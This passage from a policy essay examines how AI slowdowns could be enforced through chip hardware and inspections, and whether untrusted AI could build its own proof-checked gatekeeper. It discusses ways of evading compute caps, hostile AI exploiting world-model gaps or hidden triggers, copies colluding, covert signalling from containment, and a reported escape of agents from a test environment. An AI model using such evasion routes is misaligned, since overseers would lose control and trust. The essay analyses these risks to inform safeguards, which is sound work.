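This partly explains the gap between Amodei's proposal and the longer ones. Lifland expects the waiting period to cause a delay of at most five months, which would just fit inside a six-month American lead. Amodei still describes pausing AI as "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it can be built safely. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China. The two governments' only step so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which limits neither side's development.

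Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, he would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause risks using up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, but giving up some of the lead is better evidence of a willingness to wait than a speech.

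Some of the opposition concerns who would benefit from the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators could be such requirements, and a slowdown would help whoever is ahead.

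Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not acting purely out of self-interest. The waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic has begun a shorter version without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, positions that a company seeking protection from regulators would not usually take. Anthropic is still not a neutral party, which is a good reason to have someone else draft the thresholds.

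Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from a similar suspicion, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. But he concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, which, unlike Sacks's objection, supports stronger outside rules. His argument applies more strongly to the White House accord than to a law that Congress writes.

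### What would end each slowdown

| Proposal | Parties | Restraint and length | Status in December 2026 | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees, addressing the US government | None; tools for a possible slowdown | A request | Does not apply |
| White House accord | Six American companies | None; controls and audits | Voluntary, with deadlines from December | Does not apply |
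| Anthropic's measures | Anthropic | 14 days before a new model helps improve others; pretraining delayed at least six weeks | Voluntary, in effect | A date for the wait; Anthropic's own judgement for the delay |
| Amodei's waiting period | Frontier developers under US law | 60 to 90 days at first | Proposed legislation | A date, which an agency could move |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers under US law | A ban on superintelligence and its precursors, for as long as the law stands | A bill | A change in the law |
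| AI Futures Project plan | The United States, China and other major powers | Slower development, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | A recommendation | High confidence in how to build superintelligence safely |
| MIRI agreement | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP and no research towards superintelligence, potentially for decades | A draft | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment |

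A pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models depends more directly on a result, since it lasts until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, improve. A government with the power to block models, which Amodei proposes, would also have to judge evidence of safety. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

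The longest slowdowns would end when experts are confident enough. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. A formal guarantee might help create that consensus, but neither the statement nor the conditions in the table require one. Among the proposals of 2025 and 2026, Aguirre's comes closest to doing so, because his appendixes suggest "provable safety guarantees" as the standard for raising the cap. If a plan depends on finishing its proofs before the restraint ends, its authors will have to negotiate that condition. Otherwise the other parties could decide to end the restraint after a few good years of ordinary safety research.

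## How to enforce a slowdown with computer chips and inspections

In a stag hunt, a developer that would prefer to wait may still race if it can't tell whether its rivals are waiting. So a plan that relies on a slowdown needs a way to detect cheating, and several advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have explored using the chips that AI runs on to do this. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas.

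Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware is one such scheme. A more detailed one is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Dalrymple came up with the idea, and ARIA commissioned three reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, gives the overview. Ammann and Dalrymple also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

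They also estimate roughly how good the checking has to be. In their model, an agreement between states is stable if the others catch a cheating state early enough that it has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. If the present balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly the same as staying in the agreement. If slow detection let the cheating state win 95 per cent of the time, the agreement would hold only if winning were less than 1.17 times as good as the present balance.

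### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

In the flexHEG design, a small computer called a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that pass through, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Its design would be public, so a suspicious government could compare randomly chosen processors with the published plans. The network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre is a promising place for it, because an outside company could replace that card without redesigning the chip.

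A sealed enclosure surrounds both parts. Its sensors might include a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect a break, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it.

Chip owners cannot change the rules on their own, because the processor accepts an update only if enough parties on a fixed list have signed it, such as five out of seven governments. The processor also needs a new update or licence at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and blocks the chip if it doesn't receive one. Petrie and colleagues point out that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, because an owner could block a signal telling the chip to stop.

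The rules can limit how owners link their chips. Chips can read one another's data only if their processors have exchanged keys, so restricting key exchange can limit the size of a cluster. Other rules can cap the total computation used for any one model. Governments could also impose no rules and use the same hardware only to prove what their chips have done. As a middle option, an owner could bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and show rivals that it had done so.

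### One forbidden training run

Suppose seven governments have set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model, and a company with 100,000 H100-class chips decides to train one with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Aguirre's conversion, the chips would need about five weeks at full speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method of counting operations that would stop the chips on the twelfth day, when they reached the limit.

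The company first switches the chips off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and sets a counter to zero. The company declares which chips will exchange data, and the processors share encryption keys only among those chips.

During training, each processor counts its own chip's operations. Whenever the chip sends out results, the processor attaches a log of how much each chip has contributed so far, and the receiving processor merges that log with its own. The log keeps a separate entry for each chip so that no work is counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up only about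 30 megabytes.

The company could claim that the chips are answering customers' questions, but the log counts every operation that could have influenced the result, however the company labels it. When the total reaches 10²⁶ operations, the processors block the next one, and training stops with a third of the work done.

The company might next save the partly trained model, restart the chips, and load the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the processors accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has confirmed where it came from or if it is provably several months old. A strict audit would stop the run altogether. If the rules instead allow data that is provably three months old, the company needs two restarts, and its five-week run takes more than seven months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take at least 30 months.

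If the company opens the enclosures, it loses the keys and perhaps the chips. If it cuts the chips off from updates, their licences run out within three months.

Most of this was still a proposal in 2025. The prototype that existed then used detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption. Petrie and Aarne expected that checking more complicated rules automatically would first require substantial research.

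### Location checks, workload records and inspections

Simpler methods would each help with part of the enforcement. A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds, including the signal's trip there and back, can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the response to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which would be difficult for anyone who had secretly resold them.

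*Workload attestation* is a signed record of what a chip has run. Such records can prove that a company's chips did not carry out a forbidden training run in a given month, provided they account for all the chips' capacity and none of the recorded work belongs to such a run. But a company can use software that keeps no such records, and a rival government may not trust the hardware that signs them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the second problem by monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world.

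Records also need interpreting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on all user prompts to AI models and all the models' outputs to find banned research. Users could disguise this research, much as they already trick chatbot safeguards.

Inspection is the most developed of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" and describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections as a common model. Those inspections combine site visits with remote cameras, satellite images and an inventory of declared material. For AI, an inspector could count the chips, check the seals and see how the machines are connected. The most demanding version, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

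| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Chips that have moved to another country | What the chips are computing; chips without a secure identity key | Possible with existing technology, but new to export enforcement |
| Workload attestation | Forbidden work on participating chips | Other chips; disguised work | Early products and research |
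| Inspection of declared data centres | Missing chips, broken seals, unexpected connections | Undeclared sites; work between visits | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| FlexHEG | Training above the limit, which it can also block | Chips made without it; several smaller models combined into one system | A design with partial prototypes |

The last row includes a loophole that counting operations cannot fully close. A company could train several specialised models, each below the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues think the models' small size would restrict how intelligent the combined system could be, and that regulators could compensate by lowering the limit.

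A bigger gap is that all four methods apply only to chips somebody has declared or built for the purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators can find a hidden data centre once it has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. That number comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even at half speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in under eight months, so a site just too small to find could still break a 10²⁶ limit within a year.

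### How long the hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would still matter for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones go on sale.

| Stage | Estimate | Completion if work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture of new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2028 to 2031 |
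| Replacement of older chips at the frontier | 2.7 to 3.9 years more | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Alternative: adding parts or new firmware to existing chips | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 |

The estimate includes no separate time for attack tests on the finished system. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, ideally including attack tests of the enclosure, but they leave tests of the complete system until after assembly. Some of their sources say a major chip change takes three years from design to release, so if testers found a serious flaw in the silicon, the slowest case could stretch from eight years to eleven.

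The replacement stage depends on continued growth in the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, today's chips would make up about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. If a slowdown led companies to buy fewer chips, the old ones would remain a larger share of the total for longer. Even after 3.9 years, most of the old chips might still work, and someone could collect them.

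Together, the two stages take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a ten-year slowdown began when the engineers started work, another form of enforcement would have to cover 37 to 79 per cent of it. Adding parts to existing chips could reduce that to 20 to 40 per cent, but an attacker may find added parts easier to disconnect.

### Cruder means for the first years

Enforcement would at first have to depend mostly on inspectors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would first find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take a week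 to perform 10²² operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban.

Within one country, governments could start by requiring accounts of chip use instead of seals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its use of chips, sort it into work that improves AI capabilities and work that does not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. A regulator could then cap the share of computation that goes into capabilities. In the paper's example of a company with no cap, that share is about two-thirds.

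Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computation, a company capped at 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent.

Much of the argument would be over which activities count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies free to spend computation on safety and on serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. Under a guaranteed-safe plan, an AI system that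 searches for proofs could help with both safety and capabilities, so a cautious auditor might restrict the research that the slowdown is meant to make time for.

In the post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" and would use the year to set up something more durable. Even the fastest hardware option would take two years, and the slowest would take about eight.

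The caps would also have to cover more than the best-known laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If auditors watched only those three, a company could avoid the caps by renting chips elsewhere.

All this is a reason to prepare before anyone agrees to slow down. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt an "Off Switch", and argue that even people who oppose a halt should want the world to be capable of one. Export controls could be a start, since the United States already has a reason to check where its chips go, and those checks could later support a treaty.

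### Abuse, tampering and commercial resistance

One objection to flexHEGs is that whoever controls the rules could abuse them. A government could favour its own companies, spy on users or shut down a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues reply that several major states should have to approve every rule, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the chips for its own ends. For example, if each rule needed signatures from five of seven governments, four governments acting together could not impose one.

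If every chip needs a licence with five signatures every three months, three governments could shut down all the world's AI chips by withholding theirs. The third report in the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), therefore includes a section on extending the life of a rule when the parties disagree. Another safeguard is a permanent set of basic permissions, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. These would let a chip do small or approved jobs even after its licence expired. But if someone found a loophole in those permissions, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

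Dalrymple originally proposed going further, with chips that would enforce the rules entirely by themselves and send no reports to any authority. The rules would also have prevented anyone from adding surveillance later. He and his co-authors now consider this probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Using the hardware only for verification may be the best way to address the fear of abuse. That would give governments little new power over chip owners, but a government that broke the agreement could carry on until the others made it stop.

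States that hold the chips could also break into them. Petrie and Aarne think national governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. When they wrote, only four devices on the market had the highest American security rating for such enclosures, and none was an AI chip.

Proponents reply that to cheat secretly, a state would have to open many enclosures without leaving a trace. If it tampered with 3,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided the damage was visible. Inspections are a good defence against secret cheating, but they can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and opens the enclosures at leisure. To prevent that, the chips have to destroy themselves before anyone can bypass the controls. A state that can make its own chips could also gradually leave the agreement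 by making chips without guarantees, so inspectors would have to monitor the factories too.

Chipmakers and AI companies may resist because of the cost, the risk of breakdowns and the need to reveal trade secrets. The chipmakers' cooperation is hard to do without, because chips generally accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable increase in cost is 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. They also estimate that encrypting an H100's data would take about 0.5 per cent of its computing power for the connection to the wider network, 3 per cent for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 11 per cent for the chip's own memory. Companies might therefore accept encryption of the network connection voluntarily, but encrypting the memory would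 need strong political support.

Petrie and colleagues expect demand to come from exporters that could sell to more countries if their chips were secure, and from companies that want to protect their models from theft. Nvidia and Amazon were already working on encryption for such reasons. Those customers have good reason to pay for encryption and signed records, but not for a processor that can stop their own training runs, so the law will probably have to require that processor.

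### Caps on computation after Anthropic's disclosure

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computation would help little if developers could build dangerous AI below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The 10²⁷ FLOP limits that Aguirre and Forethought proposed would not have affected them, and the flexHEG in the example above would have let their training finish.

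The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and that regulation had not covered the Hugging Face incident because it relied on this threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

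A count of training operations has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability for other reasons too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of the computation. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from later training in reasoning, from data that other models generate, and from copying the outputs of stronger models. A count that leaves out the computation behind those steps will underestimate the model's ability.

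In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out a problem with the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would let companies publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, inspectors may soon be unable to monitor every such cluster. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement about training compute covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more. That weakens the objection, but the less powerful models still matter if they are good enough to help with AI research.

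Chips remain relevant despite the disclosure. McCandlish still considers computation an important foundation of AI research, and a hidden site would need Anthropic's methods to match Anthropic's efficiency. The computation total for one training run also leaves out the failed experiments that led to it, which favours caps on all of a company's capabilities work, like Dean and Larsen's, over caps on single runs.

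Better algorithms would also make a compute cap less effective while everyone waited for the hardware. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate Aguirre cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after 3.7 years and 7 × 10²² after 7.9. To train it in four months, a hidden site would need about 340 H100s in the first case and seven in the second, which is fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

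A slowdown should slow algorithmic progress, because fewer people and chips would be working on algorithms, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself for this reason. FlexHEGs would let governments lower the limit with a signed update instead of new hardware. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the rules, and with them many old chips that have no guarantee processor. A plan that relies on a cap therefore needs a schedule for lowering it and a date after which counting chips will no longer be enough.

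## How to judge whether untrusted AI can build its own gatekeeper

Even during a well-enforced slowdown, someone would have to build the gatekeeper, and the plans rely on advanced AI to do most of the work, including writing the world model, finding the proofs and training the system that the gatekeeper approves. This is circular, because the gatekeeper is meant to make advanced AI safe to use. If its builders could already trust that AI, they would have much less need for a gatekeeper.

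People can let an untrusted AI work on its own gatekeeper wherever they can check the work without trusting the AI. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, for example, no matter who solved it. Someone judging a plan therefore has to ask which parts of the work people can check this way.

### Three jobs for one AI model

In its 2024 thesis, ARIA planned to copy an existing frontier model several times and train the copies for different jobs. Some would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and others would search for proofs. A final copy would be trained to be easier to verify and then become the controller.

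Copies of the same model may share blind spots, so one copy's approval of another's work is weak evidence. If the original model were hostile, all the copies might be too. davidad thought that careful design and large groups of AI systems could make collusion very unlikely. But if only two systems checked each other, he thought they would almost certainly collude once they became capable enough.

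### Bad proofs and bad controllers

The AI that searches for proofs might submit an invalid proof by mistake, or to get an unsafe controller approved. In either case, the checker finds the invalid step and rejects the proof, and the controller stays switched off.

The same is true when AI guides the verifier's own calculations. davidad wanted AI to supply *heuristics* (rules of thumb about where to look next) only in algorithms where a bad heuristic wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. One such algorithm is *branch and bound*. Suppose the verifier has to show that no power line ever carries more than 500 megawatts (MW).

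1. It calculates an upper bound for all conditions at once and gets 540 MW, which is too high to prove anything.
2. It splits the conditions into cold days, with a bound of 480 MW, and hot days, with a bound of 510 MW.
3. It splits the hot days into windy ones (470 MW) and still ones (495 MW). Every bound is now below 500 MW, so the proof is complete.

The AI only suggests where to split. With bad suggestions, the verifier might need a thousand splits instead of two, but each bound would still be correct. If the verifier ran out of time, nobody would deploy the controller.

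A hostile AI could still look for a bug in the checker. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposes verifying the checker too, in a proof assistant such as Lean. He argues that this doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because people can do that verification by hand. Since Lean has had bugs of its own, it would be sensible to run a second checker written by a different team.

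A hostile AI could also supply proofs only for controllers that exploit a gap in the world model, and pretend it can't find any for safer controllers. In an April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA described certificates showing that a solution is unique as well as correct. These would help because the AI couldn't choose among several correct solutions to suit its own aims.

Estimates give weaker protection than proofs. ARIA's 2024 thesis also allowed methods that become accurate only as computing power grows without limit. The checker would confirm that the AI had used random numbers from a public source, so that the AI couldn't pick convenient samples. But for some of these methods, nobody would know how far the estimate was from the truth when the calculation stopped.

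Checking the proof also protects against a badly trained controller. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can hide a trigger in a neural network so well that testers have almost no chance of finding it. A proof has to cover every input the world model allows, so no valid proof exists if one of those inputs is a trigger that would make the controller cause a blackout. The utility must still make sure that the controller it switches on is the one the proof covers.

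Another option is to have AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code, then verify the code. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), this also limits what the finished system can do. A physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother's face, because she can't explain how she recognises it. The code would likewise lack any skill that the AI can't write down and verify.

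### A valid proof of an unsafe controller

The checker offers no such protection against a flawed world model. Imagine that the power-grid controller serves a city that uses 1,200 MW on a sunny afternoon. Rooftop solar panels supply 300 MW. Three power lines bring in the other 900 MW, 300 MW each, and each line can carry up to 500 MW. The city also has a 450 MW gas plant that can start within ten minutes. (All the numbers are invented.)

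The human operators used to keep the gas plant running on such afternoons. The AI controller switches it off, because imported power is cheaper, and starts it only when a line fails. According to the world model, this is safe. When one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each. Within ten minutes, the gas plant reduces total imports to 450 MW, which a single line could carry. The city loses power only if a second line fails during those ten minutes. If each line fails once in 30 years on average, the chance of that is about one in eight million per year, within the utility's limit of one in a million. The proof is valid, and the checker accepts it.

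But the model wrongly assumes that solar output depends only on the weather. When a line fails, the voltage dips, which makes this city's solar panels disconnect. The two remaining lines then have to carry 600 MW each. Safety equipment cuts them off within seconds, and the city loses power before the gas plant can start. If half of all line failures happen on afternoons like this one, the chance of a blackout is about 5 per cent per year, nearly 50,000 times the limit.

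The old operators were safe from this, perhaps without knowing it. With the gas plant running, the two remaining lines would have carried only 375 MW each, even without the solar panels.

The failure in this example could happen without a hostile AI. Training rewards the controller for cutting costs within the specification, and a safety margin against an event missing from the model only adds costs. Training therefore tends to remove the margins that protect against the model's mistakes. A hostile AI could also leave out the link between voltage and solar output on purpose, and the checker would still accept the proof.

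A flawed specification can pass in the same way. ARIA's 2024 thesis includes a sample specification that limits the chance of the AI controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To apply this to a power grid, somebody has to define "nothing." The specification works if "nothing" means that the old operators take over. But if it means that nobody runs the grid, the city would lose power anyway, so no blackout ever counts as the AI's fault. An AI could then easily prove that any controller meets the specification.

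### Whether people would notice the omission

ARIA's main answer is that teams of people must audit the world model before anyone relies on it. Dalrymple argues that this is feasible because scientific principles and safety requirements are much simpler than engineering plans. People would check the principles and requirements, and the verifier would check the plan. As a precedent, he cites Google's several billion lines of code and says at least three people have reviewed every line.

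However, the auditors of the grid model would have to notice a link that is missing from it, whereas code reviewers mostly look for mistakes in the code they are given. There are several ways to make the auditors more likely to notice a missing link.

- The modellers can make fewer assumptions. If the model allowed solar output to fall to zero at any moment, the verifier would consider losing a line and the panels together, and would reject the controller. The utility would pay for this by running the gas plant more often.
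- Software can show the auditors where to look. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA wants tools that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
- A monitor can compare the model with incoming data while the controller runs. It might notice that small voltage dips disconnect a few panels. If it didn't, the first clear sign of the error would be the blackout.

Auditors will want AI to explain the model to them, which again raises the question of whether to trust the AI. davidad warned that reading a language model's output can't replace understanding the formal text, because language models often produce false statements. A utility could test its auditors by removing some known links from a model and counting how many of the omissions they find.

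The amount of work needed to audit a model of the whole world is also a problem. Kolly and Segerie expected the AI to draw on about two million scientific papers and people to verify the model line by line. If three experts each spent an hour checking what the AI took from each paper, the audit would take 3,000 person-years. Kolly and Segerie note that only a handful of the papers contain crucial information. Checking only one paper in a hundred would cut the audit to 30 person-years. But someone has to choose those papers, and if the AI does, it may leave out the one about solar panels and voltage.

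### Keeping the work in a secure setting

ARIA's April 2025 call divided the work by how dangerous the AI was. Systems at or below human level would help experts write the models and specifications. A more advanced system, "unsafe to deploy directly", would produce the controllers and proofs while confined to a secure computing environment. This division is sensible because a program can check the stronger AI's work but can't check the models and specifications.

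Dalrymple's list describes what the secure environment would need:

- Developers formally verify its software before they train a model large enough to pose a serious accident risk.
- The programs run in a fully predictable way, so that nobody can send the AI signals through small variations in how its computer behaves.
- Each plan that comes out has to be simple, so that it has no room for a hidden copy of the AI or a long message from it.
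- Guards control access to the machines, which erase their secrets if someone breaks in.

He thought these measures would be roughly sufficient. He cited HACMS, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, as evidence that unhackable isolation is possible. Its verified software withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. A proof that an environment is secure also depends on a model of that environment. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 used a route its tests had left out.

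The AI that searches for proofs could be easier to contain than the AI that writes the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would have little information about the outside world and no way to act there. The AI that writes the world model can't be trained so narrowly, because it needs information about power lines, solar panels and the people who use them.

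ARIA had planned to fund an organisation to run what it called, in a June 2025 document, a "secure production facility" for this work, but it later cancelled the grant. In a November 2025 interview about the decision, Dalrymple told ARIA that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to come soon from frontier AI by default. He also hoped AI companies would train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, since a trusted checker is harder to fool than ordinary software tests. But the checker would reward a proof just as readily if the specification were bad, so this training could improve AI's proofs without improving the specifications.

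### Nate Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI raised a deeper problem in a comment on davidad's 2022 post. He used a standard thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate without having any other large effect on the world. This would require very advanced technology. Under davidad's plan, people would write a theorem stating that a particular policy does this safely, and an untrusted AI would search for a policy and a proof.

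Soares thought that finding such a policy might amount to building and aligning an AGI, which the plan was supposed to avoid. He also thought that any AI able to find it would be putting "adversarial pressure on your theorem" by searching for policies that satisfy the theorem in unintended ways.

Elsewhere in the comments, davidad accepted that the planning part of his architecture would need to contain "enough AGI". In his view, the formal specification would point that AI at the right goal, and the verifier would check the result. This answers part of the first difficulty, because the AI's own goals don't have to be good if its plans must pass the check. But people would still have to build an AGI and keep it contained while it worked. This objection is weak for the power-grid controller, which people could design without an AGI, but much stronger for a system meant to end the acute risk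 period.

The second difficulty is the solar-panel problem again, with a far more capable AI looking for the gap. davidad's answer was to use a wide set of models instead of one. A dangerous policy would then fail because the harm would show up in at least one model. But if the set is too wide, no useful policy will pass either. Soares thought much of the plan depended on getting this balance right, and that it should be possible to demonstrate the balance with a small example. He reported that davidad agreed. Despite his doubts, Soares thought a theorem of this kind would be valuable.

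Another commenter thought the danger came earlier, when building an AI that understands things its makers do not. davidad replied that the world model would mostly bring together existing scientific knowledge, and that the new ideas would be in the engineering, which the verifier can check. If he is right, experts can audit the model against what they already know, but if the model depends on new science, they will have to judge claims that only the AI understands.

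### The self-improvement threshold

Kolly and Segerie thought the AI needed to write the world model would itself be dangerous. They believed it would have to be more capable than an AI that can publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded the ability to publish there as the threshold for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. A laboratory could therefore use such an AI to build a stronger one instead of writing the world model, and so could its rivals. Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan "demands robust global coordination", which would have to be in place before the modelling could safely begin.

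They also expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it could write the world model, so they thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI do that research, might be more realistic.

Kolly and Segerie don't explain why conference papers should mark the threshold. An AI that can write a good paper won't necessarily improve itself quickly, since experiments also take time and chips. But their conclusion holds even without rapid self-improvement if the same AI can speed up both the safety work and the race, and competition rewards the race. ARIA's decision to wait for general-purpose AI instead of training its own makes the tools for building a gatekeeper more likely to arrive at the same time as the systems the gatekeeper should control.

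Dalrymple might reply that weaker AI can do more than people think. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article recalled disagreeing with him over whether AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. The reviewer was very sceptical, while Dalrymple was more optimistic about what skilled users could get out of such systems. If AI below the threshold can write a good enough world model, the modelling can start before an agreement. The objection also matters much less for a single power grid, which needs a far smaller model than the whole world.

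### What proof checking can do and what needs time

| Part of the work | Protection if the AI is wrong or hostile | What a slowdown has to make time for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | The checker rejects invalid ones | Very little, once the checker is ready |
| Training the controller | An unsafe one has no valid proof, if the model and specification are right | Very little beyond the training itself |
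| Writing the world model | Audits, cautious assumptions and monitoring | Finding missing causes, especially in a model of the whole world |
| Writing the specification | Audits and public debate | Agreeing on what counts as harm and how much risk to accept |
| Running the most advanced AI | A secure environment | Building and verifying the environment before training starts |

The last row implies its own slowdown, because a developer that verifies its computing environment before training a dangerous model, as Dalrymple requires, has to postpone training until the environment is ready. A rival that skips this step can start sooner, and no proof about the first developer's AI will restrain the rival. Dalrymple lists this as a separate problem, and his solution is a set of limits on computation that are, in effect, worldwide.

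The time the audits need depends on the AI. ARIA's 2026 thesis assumes that AI agents can help greatly with formal methods without requiring blind trust, but it states that this benefit will vary with the agents' alignment and reliability.

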